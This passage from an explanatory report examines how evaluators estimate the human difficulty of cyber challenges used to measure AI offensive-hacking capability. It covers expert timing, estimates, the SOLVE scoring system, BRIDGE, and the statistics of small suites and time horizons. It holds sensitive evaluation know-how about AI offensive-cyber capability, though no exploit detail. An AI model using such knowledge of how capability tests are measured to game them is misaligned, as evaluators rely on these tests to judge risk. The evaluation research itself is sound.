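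Qualifications only partly solve the problem. Lin and colleagues collected certificates, lists of published vulnerabilities and self-ratings from their ten professionals. The four who listed the OSCP, a well-known practical certificate in penetration testing, scored between 25.4 and 68.4 in the study, while the whole group scored between 25.4 and 111.4. A client might have hired any of the ten as an expert. XBOW found a similar gap in its test, where the most senior tester solved 88 challenges and the other four together solved only about three that the senior tester had not.

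Specialty matters as well as seniority. On a scale from 0 to 10, Lin and colleagues' participants rated themselves an average of 7.4 for web hacking but only 4.2 for cryptography. One participant, who runs a penetration-testing firm and has found critical flaws in widely used software, gave themselves 8 for web hacking but 2 for reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program operates). That person would be an excellent choice for timing a web challenge but a poor one for reverse engineering. If two specialists each solve a challenge in two hours and an expert from another field takes eight, including the third expert raises the geometric mean from 2 hours to 3.2. Such mismatches may explain some of the variation that looks like luck in a small timing study.

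Cybersecurity may be especially vulnerable to this. METR notes on its current methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for cybersecurity or machine learning. If less experienced people are slower, METR's cyber tasks could look longer than equally demanding software tasks, making a model appear better at hacking than it is.

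Familiarity with the system can matter more than general skill. In a small experiment, METR had outside contractors fix real problems in its software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times, which makes sense because the models were also new to the code.

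A skilled outsider is the natural comparison for a private challenge, since only the author knows the target beforehand. But the outsider's time is not an estimate of how long a real attacker would need, because an intruder who had spent weeks inside a company's network might do the same work much faster. METR warns that its times probably overstate how long a professional would take on familiar work. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the times too short, but the two errors may be very different in size.

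An evaluator can deal with much of this by defining the expert before recruiting anyone. The definition should be one that someone else could apply, such as "a professional with at least three years of web penetration testing, who has not seen this application." Having each candidate solve one or two short challenges with known times also helps. The results provide evidence of skill that does not depend on certificates or self-confidence, so the evaluator can exclude people before the timing starts instead of after they fail.

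### Whether experts may use AI

METR barred AI tools from the HCAST sessions, checked the screen recordings for violations, and removed attempts that broke the rule. It allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, a separate collection of machine-learning tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores.

The case for banning experts from using AI is that it keeps the difficulty scale fixed. If experts use the latest AI, the measured length of a challenge will fall each time a better model comes out, even though the challenge has not changed. Two models tested a year apart would then be measured on different scales. Hack The Box's median solve time fell from 1,564 minutes in 2024 to 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026, and the company attributes this to AI. The number and mix of challenges also changed, so AI's share of the fall is unclear.

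The RAND trial was a controlled comparison, although it used older chatbots. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. At those ratios, a challenge that takes four hours without AI would take novices 1.8 hours with it and technical participants 2.9 hours. The true gain would be larger if AI helped some slow participants finish just before the deadline, because their long times would have made the AI group look slower. The models' safeguards also hindered the AI group, half of whom had at least one request refused.

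Agents that act on their own make the problem much worse. In RAND's follow-up, Anthropic's Claude Code solved each challenge from the trial in under an hour, with little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. If an expert could start such an agent and wait, the recorded time would measure the agent's speed, and comparing another AI model with that time would show nothing about how hard the challenge is for people.

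The case against banning AI is that it makes the experts' work less natural. In Schachner and Wachter's survey, only 31% of respondents had never used AI in their work. Someone who normally asks a chatbot for the syntax of a command will be slower without it, and this effect will probably grow as people lose practice at working without AI. A ban is also hard to enforce without recording the screen, and even then an expert could use a phone. METR recorded audio as well, but someone working from home could still use a phone silently.

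Another reason to ban AI assistants is to keep a private suite's challenges out of AI developers' logs. An evaluator that wants to study AI-assisted experts can supply its own assistant. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes this arrangement at a 24-hour university competition, where every participant used an assistant that the researchers provided and that recorded all prompts and answers. This arrangement would keep the challenges private if the assistant were an open-weight model running on the evaluator's own machines.

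The time experts take without AI should remain the main figure, because its meaning changes least from year to year. If the budget allows a second group that uses AI, the evaluator should report that group's times separately, with the model's name and the date. No one should attempt the same challenge in both groups, because someone who has already solved it can no longer provide a first-attempt time.

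## Can difficulty be judged without timing anyone?

In the illustrative budget above, timing three experts on a 24-hour challenge costs £7,200, and the result can still be wrong by a factor of two. An evaluator that cannot afford this can use the author's difficulty label, ask another expert to estimate the hours, score the challenge's features with a formula, or infer the difficulty from which AI models solve it.

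### The author's label

An author who has just built a challenge can label it "easy" or "hard", or assign it points, in a few seconds. The points in NYU CTF Bench range from 1 to 500 and come from the challenges' writers, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*.

Challenge authors' difficulty labels can be quite good within a single competition. Irregular tested its own scoring system on challenges from DownUnderCTF, a large Australian event, and concluded that the system predicted the results about as well as the authors' labels did.

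The main weakness of difficulty labels is that different authors have no common scale. A challenge labeled "hard" at a university event might be easy at a professional one, and an evaluator that buys from three suppliers may get challenges labeled "hard" by three different standards. Labels also don't state how many hours a challenge takes a person, so they can't be used to calculate a time horizon. A supplier contracted to deliver ten hard challenges also has a financial reason to label a borderline one "hard".

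### An expert's estimate in hours

Estimating difficulty in hours solves the problem of units. The evaluator shows a professional the challenge and its solution, describes the kind of person who would attempt it, and asks how long that person would need. AISI relies on such estimates for most of its suite but warns that they could be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues estimated times for the METR tasks that had no successful timed attempt, based partly on how long informal test runs took and partly on measured times for similar tasks.

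Kwa and colleagues also directly compared estimates with measured times for six faults from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software faults. The collection's creators had people sort the faults by how long a repair should take, and METR then timed its contractors as they repaired the six.

| Estimated time | Midpoint METR used | Faults timed | Average measured time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
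| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes |

The estimates for the longer repairs were close, but the repairs expected to be quick took more than eight times the midpoint of their estimated range on average. These four repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one took less than 15 minutes.

Six faults are too few to give a reliable correction factor, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The estimators had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the software, while METR's contractors were new to it. Learning the software adds proportionally more time to a five-minute repair than to a two-hour one. For a cyber challenge, the evaluator should therefore tell the estimator exactly what the imagined solver knows at the start. The estimator, who has seen the solution, must also imagine not knowing where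 the flaw is.

Random errors in expert estimates distort results less than consistent errors in one direction. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, reports that adding random errors to the human times barely changed its results. But the times for most of its longer tasks are estimated, not measured, so a consistent error in those estimates could make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

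METR increasingly relies on estimated times for long tasks, which matter most for testing the strongest models. When it expanded its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured times fell from six to five. In the same update, METR (2026) revised the human times of 13 tasks without changing the tasks. AISI also has only a few timed attempts at its six longest challenges.

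### From AI-assisted guesses to ten professionals

The self-funded project that became Lyptus Research's study of cyber time horizons, by software engineer Sean Peters, shows how much a study can depend on estimates. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five collections of tasks.

| Collection | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
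|---|---:|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, after timing a few tasks |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | AI-assisted estimates |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First-solve times |

For the AI-assisted estimates, Peters first estimated a few tasks by hand. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, then used these as reference points to estimate a batch of tasks, and Peters reviewed its answers. This process continued through the collection. For the two collections of competition puzzles, the reference points were Cybench challenges with known first-solve times.

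Only the 40 Cybench tasks, 7% of the total, had times recorded in competition. Peters hoped to collect more from old competition websites, but most pages were missing or inaccessible. Peters also acknowledged relying more on the AI for longer and more complex tasks, where a security professional's judgement would have helped most.

The note put the 50% time horizon of the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. A reader commenting on the post objected that first-solve times reflect the fastest team, not a typical expert. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for the short time horizons, because first-solve times were the main reference for the other estimates. The error had probably spread to the estimates for challenges with no first-solve times.

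In late 2025 Peters and Jack Payne announced a larger study. It became the main output of Lyptus Research, a new Australian not-for-profit whose origins Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Peters planned to pay one security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where those existed. The finished study involved ten professionals and added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to the five earlier collections. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that it produced a dataset of 291 tasks with time estimates that the professionals had calibrated.

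The professionals cannot have timed every task thoroughly. Lyptus Research asked its best-matched recruits for at least 30 hours each. At 30 hours each, ten people would supply about one hour per task, which is too little when some tasks take many hours. The 291 human times are therefore best understood as estimates informed by some real attempts.

Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had 50% time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Among models released since 2024, the time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, the 6-minute horizon Peters found would grow to only about 26 minutes in a year, and less than a year separates these models from the ones Peters tested. Most of the jump from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours therefore probably comes from differences between the two studies.

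Better human times may account for much of the difference, but Lyptus Research also changed the limits on the models. Peters had given each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls (commands or other actions). The 2026 study allowed two million tokens, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising this to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Joining the 2025 and 2026 results into one trend would therefore be a mistake.

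Neither Clark nor The Decoder reports how far the professionals' estimates were from measured times on the tasks that had both, which is the figure an evaluator would most like to know. Lyptus Research has published its data, so other evaluators may be able to calculate it before they rely on their own estimates.

### SOLVE and the hardest part of a challenge

Irregular developed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make expert judgement more consistent. Someone who knows the intended solution answers a fixed set of questions about the challenge, and a formula turns the answers into four component scores from 0 to 10.

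| Component | What the scorer judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How long, readable and complex the code is, and how much of it is open to attack |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many kinds of flaw are involved, and how widely they are spread through the code |
| Exploit development | How hard the attack is to write and deliver, and how many techniques it needs |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge, such as cryptography, the solver needs |

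A second formula, a "smooth maximum", combines the four component scores into an overall score close to the highest of them. This makes sense because a challenge with an extremely well-hidden flaw is hard even if the attack is trivial once someone has found it. An ordinary average would hide that difficulty. Components of 9, 2, 2 and 2 would average 3.75, and Irregular classes challenges scoring under 4 as suitable for a newcomer. Scores from 4 to 6.9 indicate a challenge for an experienced researcher, 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and 9 or more for someone with top-level skills.

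The scores let Irregular track progress without measuring hours. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a group of hard challenges, built using SOLVE, of which the leading models solved almost none until mid-2025. By late autumn that year, they were solving roughly 60%.

To test SOLVE, Irregular scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the scores with the challenge authors' four difficulty labels, the number of teams that solved each challenge, and the first-solve times, using a logarithmic scale for the last two. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. The 95% intervals are approximate and based on the sample size.

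| SOLVE score compared with | R² | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authors' labels | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Number of teams that solved it | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| First-solve time | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

These are good results for a method that needs no competition. The R² between the number of solving teams and the first-solve time was itself only 0.88, and Irregular argues that no score should be expected to beat that. But with only 16 challenges, the true relationship could be much weaker than these results suggest. Irregular also chose the challenges to cover a wide range of difficulty, and it is easier to tell a beginner's puzzle from an expert's than to rank several hard ones. One of the 16 had no solvers, so Irregular entered its first-solve time as 48 hours, the length of the competition.

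Predicted hours can also be far off even when R² is high. Suppose the natural log of first-solve times across a suite has a standard deviation of 1.5. With an R² of 0.72, predictions based on the score would have a typical error of about 0.8 on the same scale, so roughly a third of them would be wrong by a factor of more than 2.2. That is similar to the uncertainty from timing a single expert, and the score would still predict only first-solve times.

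Irregular describes SOLVE as subjective. Scorers tend to judge a flaw by comparing it with others they have seen, and different experts may give the same challenge different scores. An evaluator could measure this disagreement by having two people independently score the same ten challenges. Scorers also need to study the solution closely, which takes time for anyone but the author.

SOLVE doesn't cover every kind of challenge either. Irregular designed it for finding and exploiting flaws in code that the solver can read, so it leaves out attacks on simulated networks and on websites whose code is hidden. For the reverse-engineering challenges in the test, Irregular gave the vulnerability discovery component a zero, which sometimes produced odd results.

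### Adding up the steps of an operation

In 2026 Irregular extended the system to multi-step attacks such as those in cyber ranges. *Introducing SOLVE+* keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds four capabilities: gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Evaluation designers divide the scenario into steps and score each step on every capability except planning, which they score once for the entire scenario.

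Within a step, the five scores *c*₁ to *c*₅ combine as follows:

step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + … + e^*c*₅ − 4)

The exponentials make the hardest capability dominate the result. Subtracting 4 removes the contribution of capabilities that score zero, since e⁰ is 1. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall, or 3.7 if both score 3.0.

The same formula then combines the step scores, this time subtracting one less than the number of steps. Finally, the evaluator adds a fifth of the planning score, up to a maximum of two points. Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian intelligence. Its hardest step scores 3.4, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, including 0.84 for planning.

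Under this formula, the total depends heavily on the number of steps. Ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to 5.3 before planning is counted, and 32 such steps, the number in AISI's The Last Ones, combine to 6.4. A long series of newcomer-level tasks would thus score close to the expert band. That may be right, since a solver has to complete every step, but an author could also raise the score by dividing the same attack into smaller steps. To compare totals, evaluators would need the same rule for what counts as a step.

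Irregular treats the total as coarse and recommends reporting each step's score alongside it. It gives scorers a written description of each point on the scales. On the scale for breadth of search, for example, zero means that the challenge supplies the target, and 10 means that the target actively hides almost everything. Irregular also requires a colleague to review the scores before it uses a new scenario. These rules should make scores more consistent, but the APT29 example only illustrates the arithmetic and does not test whether people find higher-scoring steps harder.

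### BRIDGE and the evidence from model results

An evaluator will run AI models on its challenges anyway, so inferring difficulty from the results seems attractive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are tasks. The probability that a model succeeds is:

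P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)])

The model's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is *b*. When θ equals *b*, the model succeeds half the time. A third number, *a*, measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

The difficulty *b* has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues calibrated it against the human times for METR's 170 tasks. They fitted a straight line between *b* and the logarithm of the human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. For a new task, they can find *b* from the models' results alone and use the line to predict the human time.

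The method works well even when results are missing. Liu and colleagues had data for only about half of the possible model-task pairs. When they randomly removed half of those data, the order of difficulty hardly changed.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded first-solve time, with an R² of 0.45. Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved, because such failures show that a task is hard but not how hard. Cybench has 40 challenges, so 92.3% must mean 12 out of 13, 24 out of 26 or 36 out of 39. The modest R² alongside such a high percentage suggests either that most of the times were similar, and so easy to predict, or that one or two predictions were badly wrong.

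They also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions. The models put the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were bunched together and did not separate the longer tasks well.

However, "too long" here means longer than the first-solve time, and a typical expert should take longer than that. BRIDGE's predictions match the times of winning teams, even though they are calibrated to METR's contractors, who worked alone. The predictions may therefore be too short for a typical expert, and the AI models' estimates may have been more accurate than the comparison suggests.

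### Difficult for models or difficult for people?

A more basic objection is that the method is circular. Suppose AI models are unusually good at cryptography and easily solve a puzzle that takes people ten hours. BRIDGE would rate the puzzle as easy and might predict a human time of one hour. An evaluator using that prediction would conclude that the models can do an hour of expert work when they have done ten, and would miss the kind of unexpected ability that a dangerous-capability test is supposed to find.

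An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that the same changes can make a task harder for people and easier for an AI model. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and gave less information about which document to look for. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had named a report by an abbreviation that did not quite match the text, and o1 often searched for the abbreviation, found nothing and guessed.

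This was one task and one model. Averaging results from many models might remove some of these quirks, but not the many that models share. In METR's data, when one model did better or worse on a task than the human time predicted, others tended to do the same, with a correlation of 0.38.

The calibration may also not carry over from one kind of work to another. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require viewing and operating a computer screen than on software tasks. A scale calibrated on software could therefore give a two-minute screen-based task a rating of 80 to 200 minutes. Cyber challenges are closer to software than these screen-based tasks are, but a suite that mixes command-line puzzles with graphical tools could have a milder version of the problem.

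Liu and colleagues defend their scale by noting that they anchored it to human times and then checked it on benchmarks whose human times they had not used for the calibration. The predicted times rose in the right order across SWE-bench Verified's four time categories and were close to the first-solve times on Cybench. The researchers also found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, in line with METR's result.

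This reasonably answers the claim that the scale is unrelated to human effort. It gives weaker support for individual predictions, because neither check used times from individual experts under controlled conditions. The SWE-bench Verified categories are estimates, some of which METR's contractors exceeded by a wide margin, and the Cybench times come from the fastest teams. The matching trend is also not fully independent, because the calibration used METR's own human times.

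For a private suite, BRIDGE's missing predictions may matter more than its inaccurate ones. Evaluators commission hard challenges partly because no current model can solve them, but BRIDGE cannot reliably estimate how difficult such challenges are. BRIDGE also needs results from weaker models to distinguish the difficulty levels of easier challenges, and Peters found that AI companies had already withdrawn several older models.

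Model results are still useful as a warning. If an expert estimates that a challenge takes eight hours but models solve it as often as they solve 20-minute challenges, someone should investigate. The estimate may be wrong, the challenge may have an unintended solution, or the models may be exceptionally good at the skill it requires. Changing the human time to 20 minutes would assume, without checking, that the expert's estimate was wrong.

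### Timing some challenges to correct the rest

A practical compromise is to collect an expert estimate for every challenge, time people on some of them, and use the difference between the estimated and measured times to correct the remaining estimates. In the hypothetical example below, an evaluator with 20 challenges has timed people on six.

| Challenge | Estimate | Measured time | Measured ÷ estimated |
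|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 2.0 |
| B | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 0.8 |
| C | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3.0 |
| D | 4 hours | 6 hours | 1.5 |
| E | 5 hours | 6 hours | 1.2 |
| F | 8 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 |

The geometric mean of the six ratios is 1.67, so the evaluator multiplies the other 14 estimates by 1.67. A four-hour estimate becomes 6.7 hours. Without this correction, a model's time horizon would be too short by roughly the same factor.

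The correction is uncertain because it rests on only six ratios. Its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.8, so the estimates may have been about right on average or nearly three times too low. For the challenge with a corrected time of 6.7 hours, a new measurement could plausibly fall between 1.7 and 26 hours. Part of that spread comes from timing so few people. The correction mainly removes the average error and cannot show which individual estimates are wrong.

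One correction factor may not suit the whole suite. In METR's small comparison, the estimates had to be multiplied by about eight for the quick repairs but only by 1.1 for the longer ones. The evaluator should therefore time challenges of every length to check whether the ratio changes. If it does, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates and measured times can give short and long challenges different corrections. With six points the slope would be very uncertain, so a single factor is safer unless the difference is large.

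The evaluator should choose the timed challenges at random within each range of lengths, rather than picking those that are quick to run or have an available specialist, which may also be the easiest to estimate. The experts should finish all their estimates before seeing any measured times. Otherwise they may adjust only the estimates for the timed challenges, which would make the correction too small. Here too, the evaluator has to treat attempts that run out of time as censored observations, or the long challenges will seem to need less correction than they do.

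For this purpose, timing one person on each of many challenges is usually better than timing several people on each of a few. Suppose that the experts' estimates and individual solve times both have a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural log, and that the evaluator can afford 12 attempts. Timing one person on each of 12 challenges gives a correction accurate to within a factor of about 1.9, compared with about 2.5 for timing three people on each of four challenges. But a single attempt is weak evidence of how hard a particular challenge is, so the evaluator may still want to time more people on the few long challenges on which its conclusions depend.

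## Why do small private suites give noisy estimates of capability?

If a model solves 12 of the 20 challenges in a private suite, its score is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The model could therefore fail most challenges of this kind or solve nearly four in five.

The interval describes the success rate the model would have over an endless supply of similar challenges, of which the evaluator happens to own 20. It comes from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a score *p* on *n* challenges, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

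[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Evaluators who report uncertainty at all mostly use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 12 out of 20 it gives 39% to 81%, which is close to Wilson's interval. But if a model solves all 20, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean there is no uncertainty about the model's ability, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%.

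Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known success rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the simple formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow. Wilson's intervals and a simple Bayesian method both worked well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple formula for evaluations with many questions, but a private cyber suite has few. Wilson's formula is easy to use and reports the uncertainty correctly, but it doesn't reduce it.

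Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose two evaluators each test one model on their own private suite, and the true success rates are 50% and 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each evaluator needs this many challenges:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

At the illustrative budget's £10,800 per challenge, each suite would cost about £4.2 million. With only 20 challenges per suite, the evaluators could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more.

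### More runs on the same challenges

Running the model again is much cheaper than buying another challenge, but it removes only part of the noise. With *n* challenges and *k* runs on each, the variance of the average score is:

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nk*)

Here σ_b² measures how much the model's true success rate varies from one challenge to another, and σ_w² measures how much its results vary between runs on the same challenge. More runs per challenge shrink only the σ_w² term. After a thousand runs on each of 20 challenges, the evaluator would know almost exactly how well the model does on those 20, but not how well it would do on 20 others.

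The benefit of extra runs depends on the mix of challenges. In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes σ_b² equal to 1/12 and σ_w² equal to 1/6. Real results can be more polarised. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, σ_b² is 1/6 and σ_w² is 1/12. The table shows the standard error of the average score for 20 challenges under each assumption. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

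| Runs per challenge | Success rates spread evenly | Always, never or half the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 7.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 9.2 points |
| Unlimited | 6.5 points | 9.1 points |

An evaluator who treats five runs on each of 20 challenges as 100 independent results would calculate a standard error of 5 points. That is about half the true figure if the results are as polarised as GPT-5's were.

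A cyber range is an extreme case because it is effectively a single challenge. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger, including the first completion of its second range, Cooling Tower. More runs could settle which version is better at The Last Ones, but they would provide little evidence about performance on other company networks.

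That narrower answer is enough for some purposes. An evaluator checking whether a software update has changed a model's behaviour may only care about the 20 challenges it has. But a government asking whether a model can attack real systems wants to generalise beyond those challenges, so it has to account for the variation between them.

The formula also assumes that the challenges are a random sample of some larger group, but nobody commissions them that way. METR mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do in one or two years. A 95% interval for such a suite accounts for chance variation in which tasks METR built, but not for its deliberate choice of hard ones.

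### Challenges with the same author or technique

Twenty challenges provide less information than twenty independent ones if several come from the same author. An author may have favourite flaws, write in a recognisable style, or build several challenges on one application. A model that solves one of that author's challenges is then more likely to solve the others.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if sharing an author makes no difference to the results, and 1 if a model always solves either all of an author's challenges or none. If each author writes *m* challenges, the suite is worth this many independent ones:

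*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose four authors write five challenges each, and a model solves 12 of the 20 on a single run.

| ρ | Equivalent independent challenges | 95% interval for a score of 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 0.037 | 17 | 37% to 79% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 32% to 82% |
| 0.74 | 5 | 23% to 88% |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports the values 0.037 and 0.74. The 0.74 is for school mathematics problems that share a template and differ mainly in their details. A score based on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The 0.037 is for SWE-bench Verified, where tasks come from 12 software projects. Even there, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

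The ρ for a private cyber suite probably falls between these extremes, because one author's challenges resemble one another more than two faults in the same software project do, but less than two versions of the same arithmetic problem. No evaluator appears to have published ρ for such a suite. A supplier that puts five different flaws into copies of one web application would raise ρ, because a model that fails to understand the application would fail all five challenges.

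Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results to correct for groups of related tasks. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correction made the standard error three times as large. But this method needs many groups. Qiu tested a similar correction that resamples whole projects. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one. If a suite comes from one supplier and a single author, its results can't be used to estimate how much the score would change with a different author's challenges.

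Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. For scores based on single attempts, this brought the interval's coverage to between 93% and 98% on suites with few sources. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system, and results from three were nearly as good. An evaluator could also estimate ρ from older models' results on its own suite, provided the suite had more than one author. The estimate may not fit every new model, since ρ varied a lot between systems.

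### Fitting a time horizon

A time horizon adds another layer of estimation, because it depends on the human times as well as the model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the method. For a task that takes a human expert time *t*, the model's chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)])

This is logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. Its two unknowns are *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. With an *h* of 2 hours and a β of 1, the model should solve 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

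The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). In the example it is 30 minutes. If β were 0.6 instead of 1, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, while the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours. Because both horizons come from one curve, they are not separate measurements. METR points out that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

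METR also gives less weight to similar tasks. Its suite of about 230 tasks contains roughly 80 families, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The upper end of the estimate depends on the few tasks that the model sometimes fails. Suppose a strong model solves every short challenge in a suite that also has six challenges that take experts ten hours each. The table uses only those six challenges and fixes β at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

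| Ten-hour challenges solved | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 6 | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 50 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 6 of 6 | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |

Solving the fourth challenge doubles both horizons, and solving the fifth multiplies them by 2.5. If the model solves all six, longer horizons always fit the data better, so no finite horizon fits best. A full fit would also use the shorter challenges, but they provide little information about where success drops to 50%.

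METR's results show how large this effect can be. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, noted that the suite then had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which made the intervals for recent models much narrower. But the intervals soon widened again as models improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that by April the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite.

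The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but reasonable changes to the analysis shifted it substantially. METR found that leaving out the public tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A broken short challenge in a private suite could flatten the curve in the same way, making the model look more capable on long tasks than it is.

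Measuring performance at higher reliability requires far more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% time horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even if a model solved all 300, the evaluator could only be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

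### AISI's six longest challenges

AISI's May 2026 analysis had most of these problems. It covered what AISI calls its narrow suite, which consists of self-contained challenges rather than ranges. AISI calculated each model's 80% time horizon from the model's runs and the human times for the challenges. It had measured just over a third of those human times. It then fitted an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models at each date.

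In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether their results marked a faster trend or a single jump.

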